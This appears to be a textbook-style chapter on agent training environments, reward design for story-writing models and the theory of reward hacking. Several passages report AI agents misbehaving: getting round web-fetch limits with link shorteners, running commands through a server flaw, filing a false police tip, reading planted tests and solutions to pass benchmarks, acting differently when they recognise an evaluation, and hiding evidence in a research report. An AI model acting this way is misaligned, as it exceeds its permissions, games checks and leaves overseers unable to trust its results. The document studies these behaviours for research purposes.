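Developers who train language models as agents do something similar on a large scale. They collect many small environments, each with its own instruction, so the model can identify its task and each task can have its own reward. A typical environment consists of an instruction, some tools, a starting situation and an automatic check that returns the reward. For a model learning to fix faulty software, these might be as follows.

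| Part | Example | What happens if the developer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A user's report of a bug | With a vaguer report, the model first has to find out what is wrong |
| Tools | Commands to read files, edit them and run the program | If it can't run the program, the model can't test its guesses |
| Starting situation | The code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug | In a larger program, the fault is harder to find |
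| Check | Tests that the faulty code fails, with a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise | With more varied tests, a fix for one special case no longer earns the reward |

The model's observations are the instruction and the output of its commands. The episode ends when the model declares the job finished or reaches a step limit. Because a computer runs the check, the developer can repeat the exercise thousands of times without paying anyone to judge the results. However, the instruction and the check are separate parts of the environment and may not match, so a model can sometimes pass the tests without properly fixing the bug.

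The boundary between agent and environment is uncertain here as well. Another program usually sits between the model and its tools. It carries out the model's commands and may cut old output when the record gets too long. This cut leaves the model with partial evidence if the program belongs to the environment, but it is a limit on the agent's memory if the program belongs to the agent. When two companies report different scores on the same task, the difference may come from these programs as much as from the models.

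A change of wording can also alter a model's behaviour while its tools stay the same. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' success rates in safety tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use. In these tests, an agent working through a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might have expected them to behave better when someone was checking.

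The models' outputs often correctly identified the setting as a test and included guesses about its purpose. The gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often gave the wrong purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

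This second experiment is more informative because only the description changed, whereas tests and real use differ in many ways at once. In the framework's terms, the purpose of the test is a part of the state that the model can't see, so the model acts on its best guess. A model that thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning that the test's designers wanted it to heed. The results concern how models behave when they meet such obstacles, not how capable they are.

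### An environment wider than its designers intended

The live web can also serve as an environment, and no designer has written most of it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The instruction, tools and starting page were simple, but the environment also included the police, because it includes everything that receives the agent's actions. Whoever set the task presumably thought of the pages as practice material.

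Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The cases arose in evaluations and internal use, so they are not evidence that any training reward encouraged the behaviour.

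In another kind of case, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages. Those limits nominally defined which requests it could make, but the services offered another route to the same pages. The agent's possible actions therefore depended on everything the tool could reach as well as on the tool's rules. A designer who lists an agent's actions by listing its tools will miss such routes.

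*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Its designers can now decide what the environment contains, but the evaluations resemble real use less closely. Hsu and Arnesen's results give some reason to worry about how well a model's behaviour in such tests predicts its behaviour outside them.

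## Can a judgement of quality serve as the reward?

Developers can test a software fix automatically, but nobody has a test that only good stories pass. To train a model to write good stories, the environment needs a judge that gives the finished text a numerical score. Most researchers build this judge from readers' comparisons or use a language model. Others have used existing chapters by novelists.

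### Learning a reward from comparisons

Readers can usually say which of two stories they prefer. Marks out of ten are harder to use because, as Wei, Zhu and colleagues point out in *UniCreative* (2026), an 8 is ambiguous without something to compare it with. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. If r is a story's score, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

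Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the reader's choice. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring story's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce such scores, using pairs of texts that people had compared. For each pair, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gives to the choice people made. If P is 73% the loss is 0.31, and if P is 27% it is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, and the network can then score texts that nobody has read.

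The formula assumes that one scale fits every comparison, so if A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, A must beat C 80% of the time. The formula also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If half the readers love story A and hate story B, and the other half feel the opposite, they get the same score, just as they would if nobody cared which one they read.

### A language model as the judge

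A language model can instead read both stories, write an analysis and pick one. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge, starting from more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. On 500 other pairs, it made the same choice as the screenwriters 68.3% of the time. A Bradley–Terry network of the same size scored 54.1%, and two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 60% and 62%. Random choice would give 50%. People disagree about which story is better, so the best possible score is probably well below 100%.

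To get more training data, Li and colleagues added pairs on which several language models agreed. Requiring agreement excludes many mistakes, but it also excludes pairs on which good judges might differ.

They then used the judge to train a story writer. Like most of these projects, theirs uses group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several stories for the same prompt and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. One story in each group served as a reference. Each of the others earned +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. On 300 new prompts, human readers preferred the trained model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59% of the time, preferred Gemini's 25% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. So a judge that disagrees with experts on almost a third of pairs can still improve a writer. However, the training examples were at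 most 2,000 characters long.

Wei and colleagues trained their judge to write its own criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card. A piece gets +2 if it wins the judge's comparison and −2 if it loses. They also subtract 5 if the model plans a short piece or fails to plan a long one. A short poem that wins but began with a plan therefore gets 2 − 5 = −3, less than the −2 for one that loses without a plan. The judge never sees the plan, so the penalty reflects the designers' view of how poems should be written, and it outweighs the judge's verdict on the poem itself.

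Even the judge's rating scale can affect what the model learns. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of story retelling, changing the scale from three points to five made the trained model's stories more logical but significantly less complete.

### Predicting a novelist's next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model without using ratings. The model receives a summary of a real novel so far, notes on its characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A second model, which stays fixed during training, then measures how much the plan helps it predict the novel's real next chapter.

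The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the second model is choosing between at each point.

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100%

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

If a plan reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. Before training, the average plan made prediction slightly worse.

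Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published since the start of 2024, 22 of them for training. People who worked in creative writing compared chapters for four of the other books. They had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring a chapter based on the trained model's plan to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it to one based on an untrained model's plan. Each estimate rests on only about 20 comparisons. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the novelist's own chapter to any of the models' chapters.

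This reward treats one author's choice as the standard, so a plan for a different and better chapter would earn less than a plan for the chapter in the book. Rewarding a chess program for copying a grandmaster has the same problem. The improvement in prediction is a usable training signal but a weak measure of quality. Its correlation with people's preferences was only 0.33.

### POLARIS

A rubric lets the designer say what makes a story good. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers bought 100 anthologies and took from them 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words by 431 authors. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a prompt to fit each story. Training took two days on four processors and cost just under $500.

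Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge in training. For each story, it fills in a rubric with six kinds of merit, worth up to 100 points in total:

- fulfilling the prompt (15)
- plot, pacing and ending (20)
- characters (15)
- voice (15)
- vivid scenes (20)
- theme and emotion (15)

Ten kinds of fault can cost up to 151 points. They include contradictions, stock phrases, over-explanation, wooden dialogue, predictability and overwrought language. The judge can also give a bonus or a further penalty of up to 8 points for something the rubric doesn't cover, and it has to support its marks with short quotations. If P, N, B and D are the merits, faults, bonus and further penalty, then

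quality = (P − N + B − D) / 108

reward = (g × quality − 1.5 × repetition − 0.8 × length error − blank) × ℓ

Here g is normally 1, but it falls to 0 if the story is almost empty, highly repetitive or far from the right length. "Blank" is 1 for an almost empty story and otherwise 0. The factor ℓ is the square root of the story's length divided by the target length, with a minimum of 0.15. The final reward must lie between −2 and 2.

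For each prompt, the model writes five stories, and the researchers add the human one as a sixth because they were concerned that the model's own stories would come to earn such similar rewards that it would have little left to learn from. They leave the human story out of the group's average reward and, after a short warm-up, count only 40% of its lead over that average. If the model's stories average 0.40 and the human story earns 0.65, the lead of 0.25 counts as 0.10, so training pushes the model towards the human story as hard as towards one of its own that earned 0.50. The judge scores the human story too, so training would push the model away from that story if it scored below the model's average.

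The researchers tested the result on 180 new prompts for stories of up to 12,000 words. GPT-5.4, then one of the strongest models, scored the stories with the same rubric.

| Writer | Score, all lengths | Score, 8,000–12,000 words | Share of requested length written, 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, three times the size | 42.8 | 24.6 | 82% |
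| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 18.5 | −11.8 | 88% |
| Trained on the judge's reward alone | 49.7 | 37.7 | 70% |
| POLARIS, with human stories added | 52.1 | 44.1 | 72% |
| Trained only to imitate the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from the judge's reward. The human stories helped mainly at the longest lengths, though the researchers ran each kind of training only once. GPT-5.4 gave its own stories a higher average score than the human ones, which is a reason to be cautious about the highest scores in the table.

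In a separate ranking based on paired comparisons, POLARIS came fourth of 15, behind GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human authors. Gemini 3 Flash judged those comparisons, and POLARIS had been trained to satisfy its preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5, which was not used in the training, ranked POLARIS second of five models on another set of prompts.

The researchers also paid two people with experience of copyediting or freelance writing to rate 60 pieces without knowing which model had written them. Qwen3.5-27B, POLARIS and the untrained model had each answered the same 20 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, POLARIS won 67.5% of its comparisons with the untrained model (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%) and 51.2% of its comparisons with the larger Qwen3.5-27B (41% to 61%). The first result is good evidence of an improvement, and the second is a tie.

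Some of the pieces were not stories, since one prompt asked for the background to research on a supermarket's computer system and another for a wedding speech. The raters also saw no human writing, so only language models have judged how close POLARIS comes to the anthologies.

The two raters differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. One gave a ghost story a 4 and called it "deeply creative", while the other gave it a 1 and called it "Just bizarre. Not scary." The automatic judge gave the same story 83 out of 100.

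### Repairing the reward

Earlier versions of the POLARIS reward gave inflated scores to short outputs, because a short story has fewer sentences in which the judge can find faults. The researchers added the factor ℓ to counter this. They made it change slowly with length because they found that a dominant length penalty often made training unstable.

Its effect is still large. Suppose a prompt asks for 3,000 words. A story of that length with half the maximum score earns 0.5. A flawless story of 1,500 words has a length error of about 0.41, so it earns

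(1 − 0.8 × 0.41) × √0.5 ≈ 0.47

The best possible story at half the requested length therefore earns a lower reward than a mediocre one at full length, although an editor who had asked for 3,000 words might well prefer a flawless story of 1,500.

Models rewarded for merits such as voice and vivid scenes also produced overwrought prose, so the researchers added a penalty of up to 20 points for it. The penalty had little visible effect. On a different rubric, where 20 is the worst mark for purple prose, the model scored 15.5 before training and 14.5 after, compared with 6.8 for GPT-5.4. The human raters also found POLARIS's language too heavy.

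A rubric's weights matter as much as its list of faults. The second rubric, EQ-Bench Longform, has 12 items, and its official formula makes a further adjustment and then counts forced poetry or metaphor five times. Rajendhran and colleagues compared this formula with counting every item once.

| Version of the 9-billion-parameter model | Official weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | 42.6 |
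| Trained only to imitate the human stories | 41.9 | 26.0 |
| POLARIS | 45.7 | 59.8 |

Both columns use the same stories and the same marks for each item. The imitating model wrote text that was barely coherent but so plain that it contained almost no forced metaphors. Under the official weights, this was enough to put it well ahead of the untrained model.

Some repairs to the reward, such as a penalty for repetition, only make explicit what the designer wanted all along, since nobody who asks for a story wants the same paragraph five times. The penalty for overwrought prose is different, because some readers enjoy ornate writing. Under the rubric, a story can lose points for too many metaphors even if each one works, unless the judge decides that its elaborate prose "earns its texture". This penalty changed the task from writing a good story to writing a good story in a fairly restrained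 style.

### The same model under different judges

Wu and colleagues combined their learned quality score with a score for length and another for format and repetition. For a 3,000-word essay, the length score is highest between 2,700 and 3,300 words. They put all three scores on a common scale and averaged them, so the quality score has only a third of the weight.

A 32-billion-parameter model learned to raise its reward without writing better. It used stock openings such as "Early morning" because they received higher quality scores. It reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes, and it added sophisticated-sounding words that contributed nothing. Extra checks for repetition and structure reduced these habits but did not eliminate them.

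The finished model, LongWriter-Zero, averaged 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a general writing benchmark, the highest of the models Wu and colleagues tested. It scored 8.4 in literature and art, below several other models. Human raters preferred it to two much larger models.

Yet Rajendhran and colleagues gave the same model an average of −27.1 on their rubric. When they asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, it typically wrote about 11,000, and in a typical story 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier ones. Differences in taste can't explain this, but the prompts partly do, because Wu and colleagues had trained the model for very long outputs and the new prompts asked for short fiction. On WritingBench the model wrote much shorter answers with far less repetition, so it would have been hard to predict the problem from a high score there.

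### From short stories to novels

The POLARIS tests are a poor basis for predicting how POLARIS would do with a whole book. The longest stories requested were 12,000 words, less than a seventh of a 90,000-word novel. POLARIS's score also fell with length, from 57.7 for requests of 1,000–2,000 words to 44.1 for the longest ones, while the human authors' score rose slightly.

Researchers who want longer works have tended to reward one chapter at a time, as Gurung and Lapata did. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes an agent that writes a chapter, updates its record of the story and then declares the chapter done. If it fails at any step, it earns 0. Otherwise, its reward depends on three language-model judges. One looks for contradictions and must allow for characters who lie and events that happen in dreams, and another judges quality.

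None of these projects trained a model with a reward for a finished novel. A reward for each chapter is easier to learn from, but it may miss what makes the book work as a whole. For example, a judge scoring chapter two can't tell whether a clue in it will matter to the ending.

### Variety

All these judges score a story by itself or against one alternative, so their scores don't reflect whether the model has opened a thousand other stories in the same way. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a spare style and 40% an ornate one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the spare style scores 0.41 higher, so a model that maximises the score writes in that style every time. Writing 40% of the stories in the ornate style would lower the expected reward.

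There is less evidence of this in practice than one might expect. The stock openings of LongWriter-Zero are one example. In the POLARIS study, one rater called the wedding speeches "generic when viewed side by side", but the untrained model had written one of them. Wei and colleagues blame ordinary text prediction, which favours safe, probable words before any judge is involved. Gurung and Lapata found that training barely changed the variety of words within a chapter, but that doesn't show whether different chapters became more alike.

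A designer could show the judge the model's earlier stories and reward new ones for differing from them. The designer would then have to decide how much quality to give up for variety.

### Whose taste?

A reward learned from one group of readers can discourage the style that a reward learned from another group would encourage. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert human writers with AI versions. When the AI models were given only a prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human writing on quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while 516 general readers preferred the AI writing by odds of 1.8 to one.

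The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. One can still fit a single score to their choices, but it describes an average preference that few of them share.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a pattern in such disagreements. It used 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 people to work out which features of a text each person valued. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared most about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes were developed and how varied the rhetoric was. A designer could therefore train a separate reward for each group, or include the reader's tastes in what the agent observes. Either would serve readers better than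 a single reward averaged over everyone, but the designer would first have to find out each reader's group or tastes.

A supporter of the reward hypothesis can say that these experiments extend the framework to goals nobody can define. In blind comparisons, people preferred the work of models trained on judged rewards, and POLARIS also improved by the standards of judges and rubrics not used in its training. A critic can say that the designers replaced the goal of writing a good story with that of getting a high score from a particular judge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge reflects the preferences of the people who annotated its training data.

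Each is right about different parts of the task. The two POLARIS raters agreed best on whether a piece did what the prompt asked, with a coefficient of 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for their overall scores. They agreed less on qualities such as atmosphere. A judge's score can stand in for the goal reasonably well where readers mostly agree. Where they don't, the designer must choose whose taste to follow before there is a single goal for the score to measure.

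People's standards can also change once they know how a text was written. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers who learned that they had preferred AI-generated text began to question their criteria for good writing, and came to see the purpose of writing in its process and intention rather than its aesthetic quality. A judge trained on their earlier choices would still reward text by their old criteria, and no judge can assess process or intention from the text alone.

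## Does maximising the written reward achieve the intended task?

The writing model LongWriter-Zero repeated passages to reach a required length, which raised its reward without improving its writing. Researchers call this reward hacking. It happens when an agent scores highly on the proxy reward (the one the designer wrote or trained) but does badly at the intended task.

The classic case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly but earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to maximise the score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong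 way round the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

By the framework's standard, this agent succeeded. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed which policy was best, as the bonus did for the cyclist who rode in circles. The targets were a means of drawing players along the course, but the score rewarded hitting them as an end in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

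### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

If no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return, the designer can safely let the agent optimise the proxy as far as possible.

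Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy reward depends only on whether the attic is clean.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the robot had only these three policies, the proxy would be safe. It gives the last two the same return, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. But the robot could also toss a coin each day to decide whether to clean everything or nothing. This policy has a true return of 1.5 and a proxy return of 0.5. Switching to it from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen would raise the robot's proxy return but leave the house dirtier on average.

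Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. If the agent can choose its actions at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. In the robot example, cleaning two rooms is as good as a two-thirds chance of cleaning everything under the true reward, but only as good as a zero chance under the proxy. Any chance between those two is therefore worse than cleaning two rooms under the true reward but better under the proxy. Ruling out all such cases requires the two rewards to agree about every policy. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies with very little randomness, doesn't help.

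With a finite list of policies, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but it can be hard to recognise. Suppose a robot can clean any set of rooms and never chooses at random. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen.

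The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing agent's proxy would count as hackable because it gives no reward for solving climate change, but no training run will find a policy that solves it. Hackability therefore doesn't guarantee hacking. They cite an earlier study in which researchers built imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five. They also cite cases in which the true return at first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so good early results are weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

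*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy encounters, and hacking occurs when maximising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy does. This definition fits the boat better because, among ordinary players, hitting targets presumably correlates with getting round the course, and that correlation broke down only when an agent maximised the score.

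### How often current models take shortcuts

Researchers measure similar behaviour in language models by planting shortcuts in a task and recording which models take them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, and gave each model files to browse alongside the game. The files for single-player games held the answer and, in some games, revealed a bug in the rules. Those for two-player games gave access to the opponent's instructions. Because the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves, a program could detect each use without a human or language model judging it.

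Each of twelve models completed five runs of each game, playing it three times per run. Averaged over the four kinds of shortcut available, the models took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model took one kind of shortcut poorly predicted how often it took another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a stored answer but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. In further experiments with five models, shortcuts became more common as the games got harder, and forbidding them reduced but did not eliminate them. Some of these cases may not have been attempts to cheat, since a model can open a file while exploring or trigger a bug by accident.

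Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks and newer models. They left the reference solution and the tests in a folder the model could open, and varied how much they warned the model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model opened or used the folder's contents.

| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
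|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general warning cut the rate roughly in half, and a precise one nearly eliminated the behaviour. The general warning is the more realistic test, because a designer can warn precisely only about a fault that somebody has already found.

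These figures count access to the files, which is not always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. But the figures leave out any shortcut that the researchers didn't plant.

The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating, and the models did so in 78% to 100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, they cheated in at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four in the table above and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that Kimi K2.5 cheated least often, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, at 76.1%. In 2025 the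 evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, warns against pooling such results into one rate. The results show that current models take shortcuts in many settings, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

The tests above also do not show that a faulty reward caused the behaviour. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flaw in the training reward, as the boat did, from cheating on a task described in words. The tests measure the second kind. Flawed training rewards may cause such cheating, but a well-designed reward could also have taught a model to persist, and that persistence could then have carried over into cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark,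 against 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning. This suggests that training plays a role, though the comparison covers a single family of models.

### A theorem about very capable agents

Cheating at Wordle does little harm. To separate ordinary failures from disasters, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent's true return with two reference values. The baseline value is the return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the return from a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world whose parts are in random places. For η between 0 and 1, a return V is catastrophic to degree η if

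V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the paper's small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In the building game Minecraft, filling the world with random blocks would be a catastrophe because it would wipe out a city that a player had spent years on. It would still be far better than the worst case, in which a malicious agent builds the city the player would most hate.

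Earlier in 2026 the same three researchers proved a theorem about agents that maximise a proxy. The designer writes the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment, and the reward depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly what each of its policies would lead to, and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. If such an agent is to achieve a true return of at least V, then

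information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. The quantity v is roughly the true return from maximising a reward that somebody wrote without knowing what people want. D measures how far V is from v:

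D(V, v) = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

Suppose only one in 100 conceivable outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. A policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what people want still leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time, because the world is already arranged largely in people's favour. Any given outcome is attainable in one environment in 1,000.

If the designer's reward names one safe outcome, the agent usually can't attain it. The agent then has no information about which of the attainable outcomes are safe, and it picks an unsafe one 99% of the time. The designer would have to name about 2,300 safe outcomes for the agent to do as well as the uninformed policy. The theorem shows that any reward must contain at least about 5,500 bits of information, or the capable agent will do worse than the uninformed policy.

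That is only about 700 characters of text, so how much the theorem matters depends on how large the numbers are in practice. The researchers consider a coding agent whose outcomes are entire histories of future observations. Describing one such history might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of them. But the only information that counts in the theorem is what separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones, and this can be much less than a full description. In the example, it is under 7 bits for each outcome the designer names, however long its full description is.

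The weakest assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. If it is bad for a power station to burn down on Monday, it is bad on Tuesday too, and one rule in the reward can cover both. A second version of the theorem groups outcomes of equal value into clusters, and p becomes the chance of attaining any member of the cluster. A robot may be unable to leave every plate in one exact position, but it can nearly always reach some arrangement in which the kitchen is clean. With p close to 1, the minimum in the example falls from 5,500 bits to about 6.

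The researchers reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, so a cluster of them may be no easier to attain than any single one. This seems unlikely for a cluster as broad as "the kitchen is clean". They could more plausibly reply that the outcomes in a broad cluster differ in value in hidden ways. For example, a robot might keep the kitchen clean by locking the family out.

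The assumption that preferences are independent of what is attainable is also doubtful. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it.

Limiting the agent's capability changes the result. The researchers prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the best uninformed policies

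with a suitably small λ. The agent then improves on the uninformed policies without moving far from them. (This requires that some of those policies are in fact better than others.) Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists without showing how to find it, and a tighter limit also restricts how much good the agent can do.

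An early version of the work defined catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent would achieve while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues now call that definition problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about such an agent. The orthogonal value avoids this problem because its definition doesn't refer to that agent. The revision doesn't affect the inequality, but under it, doing worse than an uninformed policy is not automatically a catastrophe.

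### Correcting the reward as faults appear

The theorem assumes a reward that never changes, but designers rarely keep a reward fixed. After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles. The POLARIS researchers added a length factor when they saw short stories earning inflated scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises this approach and proves that the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. The researchers who proved the catastrophe theorem also recommend updating the reward as the agent acts.

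They accept that a designer can usually patch a fault after finding it, but they worry that there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance. The experiment with warnings gives this worry some support, although it changed the instructions and not a reward. Four of the five models almost never took a shortcut when the researchers had described it precisely, but with only a general warning, those four still took it in 12% to 25% of runs.

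Most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing". In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that designers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice by taking some care. More recent cases are less reassuring. Roth and colleagues cite reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

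Correction also depends on somebody noticing the fault in time. Anyone watching the race could see that the boat was going in circles. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a fault that would be harder to notice. An AI system doing research tests a safety method, gets good scores, and leaves out evidence that the model under test had recognised the test, so its report would look like a success.

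### Does a trained agent seek reward?

The framework uses reward to measure how well an agent has done, but this doesn't make reward the agent's own aim. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training generally won't produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. He uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

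His argument starts from what reward does in training. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network, strengthening whatever led it to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin, so that it becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. If it has come to aim at tidiness, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of tidying.

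Turner argues that training an agent on reward need not make it aim at reward. One objection is that certain learning algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward. He replies that evolution selected for reproduction but did not produce people who aim only at reproducing. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training.

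Suppose a robot earns reward for reaching a goal, and in every training building the goal is the only red object. Training reinforces heading for the goal and heading for red things equally. In a new building where the only red object is a fire extinguisher, the robot may skilfully navigate to it and earn no reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Marklund and colleagues summarise a semi-formal definition that Di Langosco and colleagues proposed in 2022. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward but its behaviour is better explained by supposing that it has a goal than by supposing that it has none.

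Unlike the boat, which earned a high score under a reward that described the task badly, the robot at the fire extinguisher earns a low score under a reward that described the task correctly. Rewriting the reward therefore wouldn't help. Its designer would do better to train the robot in buildings with other red objects.

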